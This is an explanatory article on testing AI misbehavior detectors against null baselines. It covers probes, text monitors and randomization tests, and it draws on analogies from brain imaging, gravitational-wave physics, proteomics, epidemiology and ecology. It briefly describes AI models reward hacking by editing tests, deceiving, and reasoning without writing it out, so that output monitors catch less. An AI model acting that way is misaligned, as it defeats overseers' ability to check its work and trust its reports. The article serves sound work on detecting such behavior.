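# Null baselines and randomization tests for AI misbehavior detectors

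## What a null baseline tests and how to compute one

A misbehavior detector is any procedure that scores an AI model's text, actions or internal activity for an unwanted behavior such as lying. Developers use these scores to choose conversations for human review and to judge whether a new model is fit for release. But a detector can do well on a test without responding to the behavior. It may be responding to the length of the transcripts, or to a chance pattern in a small data set, and developers can't tell this from the test result alone.

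A null baseline is the score a detector gets after researchers remove or scramble the thing it should detect. The null model is the randomized system, ordinary system, or scrambled data that produces this score. A probe that scores 0.90 on real lies looks much less impressive if it also scores 0.88 on an untrained network. In a randomization test, researchers build many null models, score the detector on each, and count how often it does at least as well as it did on the real system and data.

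### Detectors that read text and detectors that read activations

Much of the work on detectors concerns reward hacking and deception. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, for instance by editing the tests that a program should pass. Deception means leading someone to believe something false. The word suggests an intent that nobody can check directly, so in practice researchers label transcripts by a rule instead. For example, a transcript might count as deceptive if the model gave a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly in other circumstances.

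A text-reading detector examines what the model wrote and did. It is usually a second language model instructed to look for misbehavior such as tampering with tests, but it can also be a list of suspicious phrases.

An activation-reading detector works from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector, often several thousand numbers long. People can't interpret these vectors directly, so a detector needs a tool that can. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b for an activation vector h, and researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to labeled examples.

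Probes came out of research on language. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's activations carried syntactic categories or the length of a sentence. They add that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network. A network that processes a sentence will carry traces of its length, or of a lie in it, whether or not the network uses them.

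Other tools need no labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers try to work out what each feature stands for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a model to describe an activation in ordinary prose. Its descriptions sometimes contain false details about the input. When a description suggests that the model being studied suspects a test, there is no ground truth to check it against, so the team built inputs that should arouse more or less suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

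These tools matter more than they did a few years ago because companies have started to rely on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work and now concentrates on present-day safety. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Part of the motive is that reading a model's output may catch less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

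OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that combines both kinds of detector, with activation probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer above them, and then further automated investigation and a human response. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A monitor that responds to the wrong thing could do well in testing and then miss the cases it was built to catch.

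### What the score measures

Most studies of detectors report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random misbehaving transcript above a random innocent one. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one misbehaving and one innocent transcript in which the misbehaving one scores higher, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

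The AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for research. In practice, anyone who runs a monitor has to pick a threshold, and then the false positive rate (the share of innocent cases that the detector flags) matters. Even a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million innocent conversations.

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but a detector can beat guessing for many reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which. So 0.5 is often the wrong baseline.

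### The randomization test, step by step

1. Choose a statistic T, such as the AUROC on transcripts that played no part in fitting the probe, and compute it for the real model with the real labels. Call the result T_obs.
2. Choose a null model that destroys the thing of interest and keeps as much else as possible.
3. Build B independent versions of the null model and run the whole analysis on each, including the fitting of the probe. This gives B null scores.
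4. Count b, the number of null scores at least as high as T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

A small p means that a score as high as the observed one would be rare under the null hypothesis, which is that the real case is just another draw from the process that produced the null models. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes this test for interpretability methods in general. T could be the accuracy of a probe or, for a method meant to find the part of a network responsible for a behavior, how faithfully that part reproduces the behavior.

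The formula adds 1 because it counts the observed score along with the null scores. Under the null hypothesis, the observed score and the B null scores all come from the same distribution, so the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), first or second with probability 2/(B + 1), and so on. The probability that at most b null scores equal or exceed it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula.

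Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive the same result differently. They start from the true tail probability, the value that infinitely many reruns would give. Under the null hypothesis, this probability is uniform between 0 and 1 for a continuous statistic. Given the tail probability, b has a binomial distribution. Averaging that distribution over all tail probabilities gives every count from 0 to B the same chance, 1/(B + 1).

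Using b/B, the share of null scores at least as high as the observed one, as the p-value produces too many false positives, even though it is an unbiased estimate of the tail probability. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, a researcher who does 20 reruns and rejects when b/B is at most 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 only reduces this to 1 in 21, because b/B is exactly zero that often when the null hypothesis is true.

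With the correct formula, 20 reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/21, about 0.048, even if the real detector beats every null model by a wide margin. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 reruns, and 0.001 requires at least 999. That takes substantial computation when each rerun means analyzing another large network. Méloux and colleagues used 20 randomized networks per test, so a result in their experiments could have a p-value below 0.05 only if it beat all 20.

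Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013), a blog post on statistics for brain imaging, relays an objection to the correction from the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso, who argue that if the effect is real, the observed score does not come from the null distribution, so pooling it with the null scores makes little sense. That is true, but it matters less than it seems, because a p-value describes what would happen if the effect were not real, and in that case the observed score does belong in the pool. The added 1 makes the test somewhat less sensitive when reruns are few, but more reruns restore the lost sensitivity.

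A small data set also limits how low the p-value can go. With three positive and three negative transcripts, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a label shuffle can't give a p-value below 1/20, however many shuffles are run. With 20 of each, there are about 138 billion ways, so the limit no longer matters. Random shuffles may also repeat one another or reproduce the original labels, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too high. Phipson and Smyth put the excess at about 2% of a p-value of 0.05 when there are 1,000 other distinct outcomes.

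A small p-value should be reported with the difference between the observed score and the typical null score, because with enough data even a trivial effect produces a small p-value. For example, on 10,000 transcripts, half of them positive, a detector fixed in advance with an AUROC of 0.52 would score more than three standard deviations above guessing and still be nearly useless.

### What each null removes

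Everything so far applies to any null model. The choice of null model decides which rival explanation the test can remove.

Label permutation means shuffling which examples are labeled as misbehavior, then refitting and rescoring the detector. This breaks the link between activations and labels while leaving the activations and the number of positive labels unchanged. This null accounts for overfitting, a serious danger for probes because activations usually have more dimensions than a data set has examples. Unless the points are unusually aligned, a linear boundary can split 40 of them in every possible way once the space has 39 dimensions, so a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit the results of 40 coin flips perfectly. Scoring on held-out examples removes most of this problem, but a score can still be inflated by luck in a small test set or by tuning the probe's settings on the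 test examples. Repeating the entire procedure, including tuning, for each shuffle accounts for both.

Shuffling labels does nothing about confounders. A confounder is a property that goes along with the behavior in the data and can produce a high score by itself. Suppose the deceptive transcripts are longer than the honest ones. Shuffling breaks the link between label and length at the same moment as the link between label and deception, so a detector that measures only length will beat its shuffled versions easily. (Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, are a relative of this null from the study of language.)

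In model randomization, researchers keep the true labels, replace some or all of the network's learned weights with random ones, and rerun the same analysis. This tests whether architecture and input statistics alone could explain a probe's score. An untrained network still turns different inputs into different activations, and a probe can often recover word choice or length from them. If the probe does as well on the randomized network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of anything the model learned.

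A null baseline can randomize all of a model's weights or only some of them. In a test of whether a language model represents the location of places, Méloux and colleagues randomized the layers that process text but kept the learned vectors for individual words, so the baseline included any geography those vectors carried. Randomizing the word vectors too would have made the baseline easier to beat. Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations as a possible null. Applying the same rotation to every example doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe, because refitting rotates the weights to match, so this null suits methods that depend on individual neurons. They call correcting for random networks "a very low bar". A probe that beats an untrained copy of the model may depend on anything the model learned in training, including grammar and factual knowledge as well as any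 tendency to deceive.

A random direction is an arbitrary vector in activation space that replaces the fitted probe, while the model and labels stay the same. This null tests whether two groups of inputs differ so much that almost any direction separates them. If they do, the fitted probe's success is no sign that its direction represents deception. In 4,096 dimensions with equal spread in all of them, a random direction typically captures about 1/64 (one over the square root of 4,096) of the separation along the best direction. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so random vectors can do much better. If researchers use the labels to decide which end of the fitted direction means "deceptive", the comparison is fair only if they do the same for each random vector. The same control works for a steering vector, which researchers add to activations during a run to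 change the model's behavior. The random vector should then have the same length as the steering vector, because adding any large enough vector will disturb a model.

Researchers can run the same test on an ordinary model, one without the suspect model's trained-in misbehavior. The suspect is often a model organism, a model trained to show a known misbehavior so that researchers can test detectors on it. If a detector separates the two sets of prompts as well in the ordinary model as in the model organism, it is responding to something in the prompts, or to something that any competent model computes about them. This null tests for effects unrelated to the trained behavior, and it is much stricter than one based on an untrained network because the ordinary model has learned to process language. However, ordinary models are in short supply, and with only one, B is 1 and the formula cannot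 give a p-value below 1/2. Researchers then tend to compare the two scores directly and estimate uncertainty by resampling transcripts, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of transcripts but not how much ordinary models vary among themselves.

Matched examples help control for confounders. The researcher pairs each misbehaving transcript with an innocent one that is similar in length, topic, difficulty or any other property that might reveal the label, then rescores the detector on the pairs. If the score drops sharply, the detector was relying on the confounder. A related baseline is a detector that sees only the confounder. If transcript length alone reaches an AUROC of 0.80, a probe that reaches 0.82 is only slightly better than measuring length. Matching covers only the properties that someone thought to match, so it can't rule out every confounder, and it usually shrinks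 the data set.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a team has 40 transcripts from a coding model, 20 with reward hacking and 20 without. A probe on the activations of one layer, chosen in advance, reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.74. There are 400 ways to pair a transcript with hacking and one without, and the probe ranks the hacking transcript higher in 296 of them.

The team first shuffles the labels 999 times, refitting and rescoring the probe each time. The AUROC reaches 0.74 in 31 of the shuffles, so p = (1 + 31)/(999 + 1) = 0.032. The team rejects the first null hypothesis and concludes that the activations are related to the labels beyond what luck and overfitting would produce.

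Then the team builds 19 untrained copies of the model, each with its own random weights, feeds them the same 40 transcripts and fits a probe to each copy with the true labels. Four of the probes reach 0.74, so p = (1 + 4)/(19 + 1) = 0.25, and the team cannot reject the second null hypothesis.

The two results are consistent. The 20 hacking transcripts do differ from the others, but untrained networks detect this difference often enough that the trained model's score is unremarkable. The difference is most likely in the surface of the text; perhaps the hacking transcripts are shorter or mention test files more often. The sensible next step is to pair transcripts by length and vocabulary and see how much of the 0.74 remains.

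A p-value of 0.25 does not prove that the probe detects nothing. With only 19 copies, the 95% confidence interval for the share of untrained networks that reach 0.74 runs from about 6% to 46%. Even the low end is above 5%, so a few hundred more copies would probably not make the result significant at the 5% level. The trained model may still represent reward hacking, and a different probe or more data might reveal it, but this experiment gives no reason to think so.

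### Exchangeability

The ranking argument behind the formula requires the labels to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that rearranging them leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Phipson and Smyth make the stronger assumption that the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis, which guarantees exchangeability, but exchangeability often fails for transcripts.

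Suppose the 40 transcripts come from ten coding tasks, four from each, and some tasks invite cheating more than others. A probe that only recognizes the task will score well, because the task helps predict the label. Shuffling labels across all 40 transcripts removes the connection between task and label, so the null scores fall to around 0.5. The team then gets a small p-value even though the probe detects tasks, not cheating.

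The fix is to shuffle labels only within each task, so that a task with three hacking transcripts still has three after every shuffle. Recognizing the task then helps the shuffled probes as much as the real one, so any remaining gap has to come from differences between transcripts of the same task. With two hacking transcripts in each task, there are six arrangements per task and about 60 million overall, which is more than enough for the test. If every task is all hacking or all innocent, however, shuffling within tasks changes no labels, every rerun ties with the original, and p equals 1. That result is correct, because task and behavior coincide completely in such a data set, and no analysis of it could distinguish a hacking detector from a task detector.

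Sometimes researchers assign labels to whole tasks, for example by planting a loophole in five tasks and leaving five clean. The task is then the unit of the experiment, so the team should move labels between tasks in blocks of four, which leaves 252 possible arrangements instead of 138 billion. It should also hold out whole tasks when it scores the probe.

In any scheme, the allowed shuffles should form a mathematical group, meaning that doing two in a row, or undoing one, gives another allowed shuffle. Shuffles within tasks and shuffles of whole blocks both meet this condition. The p-value is no longer guaranteed to be valid with a hand-picked set that isn't a group, such as only the shuffles that move exactly half of the positive labels.

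### When the report gives the best of many layers

The team in our example chose its layer in advance, but researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. The p-value computed for that layer alone is then too small. With 32 independent layers and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Méloux and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging, where a failure to correct for multiple comparisons produced apparent responses in a dead salmon.

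The maximum statistic corrects for this by also selecting the best layer in each null run. For each shuffle, the team refits the probe at all 32 layers with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the highest AUROC. It then compares the observed best score with these 999 maxima and applies the usual formula. If 214 of the maxima (another invented figure) were at least 0.74, p would be 215/1,000, or 0.215, and the result that looked significant at 0.032 would no longer be significant. Because each shuffle uses the same labels at every layer, the null maxima account for the similarity between layers without the team having to model it. With untrained copies, the team likewise uses the score from each copy's best layer.

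A cruder method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of layers. For 32 layers the threshold becomes 0.05/32, about 0.0016, and no p-value can get that low with fewer than 639 reruns. The added 1 matters a great deal here, because without it a p-value can be 0, which passes the corrected threshold however many tests there are. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no real effect in any of them, where around 30 genes will get b/B = 0. Screening 30,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for one that tracks deception has the same problem.

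Besides the layer, researchers choose the token at which to read the activations, the strength of the probe's regularization and the wording of the prompts. They should make any choice that was based on the final score again in the rerun. Alternatively, they can make all these choices on one set of transcripts and test once on another, but a team with 40 transcripts rarely has enough to set some aside.

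## Null data in brain imaging, physics, proteomics, epidemiology and ecology

Several sciences relied on null data long before anyone trained a probe for deception, and their mistakes are well documented. Brain imaging is most similar to work on AI detectors, because its researchers also search a very large number of measurements for the few that correlate with a behavior.

### Brain imaging: a dead salmon and made-up tasks

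Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical image has about 130,000 voxels. The standard analysis tests whether each voxel's signal differs between periods of task and rest. Even at a threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels will pass by chance.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon for *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a 2009 poster that became a 2010 paper. They showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared scans from the photograph periods with scans from the rest periods, accepting voxels with p < 0.001 that formed clusters of at least three. They found a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the salmon's brain cavity and a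 smaller one in its spinal column.

Two standard corrections each removed both clusters, even when the team raised the allowed error rate from 5% to 25%. One controls the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the image. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results.

Every major software package already offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, between 60% and 75% of the relevant papers corrected for multiple comparisons, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 presenters did. The others tended to use a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size. The error rate of this method is unknown because researchers applied the same cutoffs to 15,000 voxels as to 45,000. Correction has since become more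 common, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017 reported corrected statistics.

Méloux and colleagues named their paper on AI interpretability after the salmon. As a null baseline, the salmon scan has two weaknesses. It is a single scan, so it shows that a false positive can happen but not how often. A dead fish also lacks the pulse, breathing and wandering thoughts that add structured noise to a living subject's scan.

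For *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) downloaded scans of 396 healthy people who had rested in the scanner with no task. They analyzed the scans as if the subjects had followed invented task timings, such as ten seconds of "activity" followed by ten seconds of rest. In some analyses they tested for activation within one group, and in others for a difference between two groups drawn at random. With no task and no real group difference, any significant result should have been a false positive. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages, for a total of 1.92 million. At a familywise error rate of 5%, about 50 of each 1,000 should have given a significant result.

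When the software tested voxels one at a time, false positive rates were usually at or below 5%. Rates were higher for clusterwise analysis, which keeps every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, joins neighboring survivors into clusters, and tests whether any cluster is larger than chance would produce. With a preliminary threshold of p < 0.01, up to 60% of the analyses reported a false result. The rate was much lower with a threshold of p < 0.001. Under the informal rule of p < 0.001 with a minimum of ten voxels, most of the software found at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

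The packages calculated how large a chance cluster can be using a formula that assumes the correlation between voxels falls off with distance like a bell curve. In the real scans, the correlation had a much longer tail, so chance clusters were larger than the formula predicted. The formula also assumes that the data are equally smooth throughout the brain, which is false. A permutation test, which estimates the size of chance clusters by rearranging the data, needs neither assumption. Its false positive rate was close to 5% in nearly all the comparisons between two groups.

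The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to 3 million analyses and caused an uproar, partly because of its claim that the results called into question "some 40,000 fMRI studies". According to the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the team asked the journal to change this to "a number of fMRI studies". The journal first declined on the grounds that the correction concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI papers had used the worst setting.

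Researchers also disputed the size of the problem. In *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, Brown and Behrmann complained in 2017 that overstatement and press coverage had cast doubt on fMRI as a whole. In a letter published with theirs, Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, objected to the headline figure of 70% false positives. Most rates for comparable tests were 20–40% at the lenient threshold and 5–15% at the strict one. Newspapers had also emphasized a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, but fixing it lowered the rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example. Eklund and colleagues replied that the 70% came from one combination of data set, software and settings, and agreed that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a picture.

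In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston argued that the method fails only at a low preliminary threshold, and that specialists already knew this. They also pointed out that every subject had the same invented schedule, so the "false" positives could reflect something that all the subjects really did at the same moments. In response, Eklund and colleagues gave each subject a different random schedule. The error rates did not fall, which counts strongly against this explanation.

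However, some of the permutation test's errors came from real signals in the resting scans, not from a fault in the test. Its error rates had reached 40% when used to detect activation within one group. In the scans from Oulu, Finland, the invented schedules happened to correlate with signals from a large vein that runs along the top of the brain. The vein is in the same place in everyone, so the effect added up across subjects, but it canceled out when the team compared two groups. After the team trained a program to remove such artifacts from the Oulu scans and used a two-sided test, the permutation test's error rate fell to about 5%.

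The field has only partly changed its practice. According to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, about 53% of the 270 papers from 2017 that used clusterwise analysis still chose a threshold more lenient than p = 0.001 or didn't report one.

### Physics: time shifts and secret signals

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny stretches of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Astronomers have no equivalent of a resting-state scan, because they can't block these waves to record noise alone. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* (2009) describes an alternative that relies on a real wave reaching every detector at almost the same time.

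Gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, so they take at most about 10 milliseconds to pass between LIGO's detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. Astronomers shift the list of candidate events from one detector by several seconds relative to the other and search again for coincidences. No single wave can produce a match after such a shift, so any matches must be accidental. Each different shift provides a new sample of this accidental background. If the detectors ran together for 0.23 years, 100 shifts give 23 years of background data.

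The false alarm rate of a candidate is the number of background events at least as loud as the candidate, divided by the total background time. For a rate F and an observing time T, the chance of at least one such background event is 1 − e^(−FT). This is a randomization test in which the null model breaks only the alignment between detectors. Each detector's noise keeps its irregularities, including sudden bursts that no simple formula describes.

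In September 2010 a small group tested the whole search procedure by moving the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave, without telling the people who analyzed the data. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the signal was louder than anything in 100 time shifts, which showed only that its false alarm rate was below 1 in 23 years. The analysts then made every possible shift in steps of five seconds on four months of data, which gave about 200,000 years of background. Five background events were at least as loud as the candidate, or 1 per 40,000 years. A loud chance event could have appeared in any of the search's six event categories, so the analysts multiplied the rate by six and reported about 1 in 7,000 years. The probability of such an event during the 0.47 years of observation was 0.00007.

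All five of those events paired the candidate's own signal in the Washington detector with a burst of noise in Louisiana, so the null data contained some of the signal. When the analysts cut out eight seconds around the candidate, no background event was as loud. They cautiously kept the five in their estimate anyway, because removing them would have meant assuming that the candidate was real, which was what they were trying to prove. A safety team looking for rare misbehavior in a large set of transcripts may have the same problem if the "innocent" transcripts include some undetected cases.

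The analysts also searched for an instrumental or environmental cause and found none. The organizers revealed that the event was fake only after the analysts had finished. Time shifts measure how often a search raises a false alarm, but a search that never found anything would raise no false alarms. The secret signal tested whether the analysts' judgment and software would miss a real signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes an earlier round, in which the organizers hid two signals and didn't tell the analysts how many there were. One was louder than all the background from the time shifts, which at the time could only measure rates down to 1 event in 14 years. A model organism serves a similar purpose for AI detectors, although the people who test a detector on one usually know which model has the planted misbehavior.

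In *GW150914* (2016), the LIGO and Virgo collaborations reported a false alarm rate below 1 in 203,000 years for the real gravitational wave that arrived on September 14, 2015. Searches still use time shifts, and *Ameliorating transient noise bursts in gravitational-wave searches for intermediate-mass black holes* (2024) describes one that used enough of them to produce 1,000 years of three-detector background.

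Extra time shifts eventually stop improving the estimate, however, because they all reuse the same recordings. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that the variance of the estimated false alarm rate levels off after a certain number of shifts. A more basic problem occurs when two detectors share noise. LIGO once ran two detectors at the same site in Washington, where one truck or tremor could disturb both. *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* explains that shifting one detector's data in time removes these shared disturbances from the background, so the estimated false alarm rate comes out too low. Label permutation likewise misses false alarms caused by confounders.

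### Proteomics: matches to fake sequences

Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins. To find out which proteins a sample contains, laboratories cut them into short chains called peptides and break these up in a mass spectrometer, which records the masses of the pieces as a spectrum. Software compares each spectrum with the peptides in a database and returns the best match, usually even if the true peptide isn't in the database. Some matches are therefore wrong, and there are far too many to check by hand.

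The usual solution is target-decoy search, which *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* traces to Moore and colleagues and to a fuller account by Elias and Gygi. Laboratories add fake sequences (decoys) to the real ones (targets), commonly by writing each real sequence backwards or shuffling it. The software searches both together without knowing which is which. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on a target or a decoy, the number of decoy matches estimates the number of wrong target matches:

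estimated false discovery rate = decoy matches / target matches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory accepts every match with a score of at least 30 and gets 4,000 target matches and 200 decoy matches. About 200 of the 4,000 target matches are probably wrong, a false discovery rate of 5%. At a minimum score of 40, there are 3,000 target matches and 30 decoy matches, and the rate falls to 1%. The stricter cutoff removes 1,000 target matches. About 170 of those were wrong, so the laboratory also loses about 830 correct matches. Laboratories typically choose a rate between 1% and 5%.

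The false discovery rate is the share of a monitor's alarms that are false, and it can be high even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain misbehavior, and a monitor with a 1% false positive rate catches them all. About 99% of its alarms are still false. The false discovery rate therefore matters more to the person who reads the flagged conversations. Target-decoy search estimates it without any examples confirmed to be correct.

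Laboratories calculate the false discovery rate differently. Some double the decoy count and divide by all the matches, including decoys. In the example with 200 decoys, this gives 400/4,200, or 9.5%. That is the share of errors in the combined list, which is higher than the share that remains after the laboratory removes the decoys. Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012), in *False discovery rates in spectral identification*, wrote that there was "surprisingly little consensus" on how to apply the method without biasing the estimate.

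A list with a 1% error rate overall may also be much less reliable for proteins that only one peptide supports. When the database is large, wrong matches tend to fall on different proteins, so they are concentrated among those with a single supporting peptide.

The decoy method assumes that decoys attract wrong matches as often as real sequences do. This assumption can fail, for example when the sample contains a slightly altered version of a protein in the database. The altered peptide resembles the real entry much more than a reversed one, so it is wrongly matched to the real entry and the decoy count misses the error. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* describes a way to check the assumption. Researchers add real sequences from organisms that aren't in the sample, such as single-celled archaea, and treat them as targets. Any match to these sequences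 is wrong, so researchers can compare the number of errors they find with the number they estimated from the decoys.

Decoys also double the size of the database, which slows the search. Kim, Lee and Park (2019) used fewer decoys in *Target-small decoy search strategy for false discovery rate estimation* and got about 99% of the same matches at a 1% false discovery rate.

### Epidemiology: drugs that should have no effect

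Reversed protein sequences and shifted recordings are artificial, but epidemiologists often need null data that keep the biases of real life. People who take a drug differ from people who don't in age, illness and habits, and these differences can make a harmless drug look dangerous.

*Negative controls: a tool for detecting confounding and bias in observational studies* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) recommends repeating an analysis where it should find no effect. This can be done with an outcome control, which replaces the outcome with one the treatment can't affect, or an exposure control, which replaces the treatment with one that can't cause the outcome. In one well-known case, elderly people who had a flu vaccine were less likely to die than those who hadn't, even before the flu season began. The vaccine couldn't yet have been protecting them from flu, so the vaccinated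 group must have been healthier to start with.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, made this check quantitative. They reproduced three published analyses on American health records. One had linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury. The other two, which used different designs, had linked certain antidepressants to bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. For these, the team tested one of the antidepressants, sertraline. All three reproductions gave large effects with p < 0.001. The team then ran the same designs on other drugs that do not cause the injury being studied, according to product labels, a reference book and the medical literature.

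If the p-values were right, about 5% of these harmless drugs would have had significant results. In the liver study, 17 of 34 (50%) did, and in each of the two bleeding studies, 33 of 46 (72%) did.

The team used these failures to correct the p-values. An ordinary p-value measures how far an estimate lies from zero effect, relative to its random error. Schuemie and colleagues instead measured how far it lies from the typical result for a harmless drug. Let y be the logarithm of the estimated odds ratio (zero means no effect) and τ its standard error. They assumed that the bias varies between drugs according to a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, estimated μ and σ from the harmless drugs, and computed

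z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

For one of the bleeding designs, μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35, so an average harmless drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. The odds ratio for sertraline was 2.2, so y is about 0.79, and its confidence interval implies a τ of about 0.07. The estimate is 11 standard errors above zero by the ordinary calculation. Calibration gives a z of about −0.3, which places sertraline slightly below the typical harmless drug, and the team reported p = 0.71. The isoniazid result remained significant after calibration, with p = 0.01.

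A larger study would not have solved the problem with the sertraline finding. More patients reduce τ, the random error, but not σ, because a bias that comes from who takes a drug doesn't shrink as the data grow. Similarly, if a probe relies on transcript length, testing it on 100,000 transcripts would only measure its misleading score more precisely.

To test the calibration, Schuemie and colleagues left out each harmless drug in turn and calibrated its p-value using the others. The number of false findings dropped to 2 of 34 in the liver study and to 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 in the two bleeding studies. They also applied the correction to estimates from 4,970 published abstracts, 82% of which were statistically significant. When they assumed a fairly small bias, only 38% of all the estimates remained significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. This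 last figure is less certain than the others because nobody had measured the bias in those studies.

The team acknowledged that calibration will also dismiss many real effects. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen made this objection in 2016 and added that researchers can't easily check whether the bias follows a normal distribution. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues responded in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*.

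It is easy to choose a negative control that cannot reveal bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* lists as a key assumption that the control shares the confounding of the thing under study. Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's zip code as a bad control in a study of diet, because it has no connection to anything and will show no bias however flawed the study is. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* used both sorts of control. Its outcome controls included ingrown toenails and hearing-aid fittings, which could plausibly reveal that one group sees doctors more often. Its exposure control split more than a million people by whether they had their flu shots on odd or even dates. That comparison could expose a programming error, but it would show no difference even if confounding had ruined the main result.

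Even a well-chosen negative control can be misread. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that a control can show no bias because two biases cancel out, and that a biased control doesn't necessarily mean the main result is biased in the same way.

### Ecology: a null that contains the effect

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond published *Assembly of Species Communities*, a study of birds on islands near New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species never shared an island, although each lived on several, so their distribution looked like a checkerboard on a map. Diamond explained these patterns mainly by competition. He argued that whichever species reached an island first, or was better suited to it, kept the other out.

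Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in *The Assembly of Species Communities: Chance or Competition?* (1979) that Diamond had not shown what chance alone would produce. Among 56 species there are 1,540 pairs, and some pairs will share no island by chance, especially if both species are rare. They took tables of birds in the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) and of birds and bats in the West Indies, with a row for each species, a column for each island and a 1 wherever a species was present. They shuffled the 1s at random under three constraints. Each island kept its number of species, each species kept its number of islands, and each species was placed only on islands whose species totals fell within the range of those it actually occupied. The random tables had many of the same patterns as the real ones, so Connor and Simberloff saw little need to invoke competition.

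Diamond and Michael Gilpin objected in 1982 that competition had already shaped the numbers that the shuffle held fixed. Suppose two species compete so fiercely that they never share an island, with species A on three of six islands and species B on the other three. Every island has exactly one species. If the shuffle keeps that total for each island, B always gets the islands that A doesn't. All 20 possible tables are perfect checkerboards, so p is 1 even though competition explains the whole pattern. If the shuffle keeps only the number of islands per species, A and B never share an island in 1 of 20 cases, and p is 0.05.

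Dropping the constraint can also mislead. Large islands have more species than small ones for reasons unrelated to competition, and a null that leaves this out will differ from the real table for that reason alone. Real tables have dozens of species, so the constraint hides only part of the effect of competition, but it is hard to say how much. In 1984, Robert Colwell and David Winkler simulated islands where they knew competition had occurred. Null models that drew on the surviving species underestimated it, because competition had already removed some species from the pool. An ordinary AI model can be a poor null in the same way. If it sometimes lies, a lie detector will respond to it too, and the comparison will make the detector look worse than it is.

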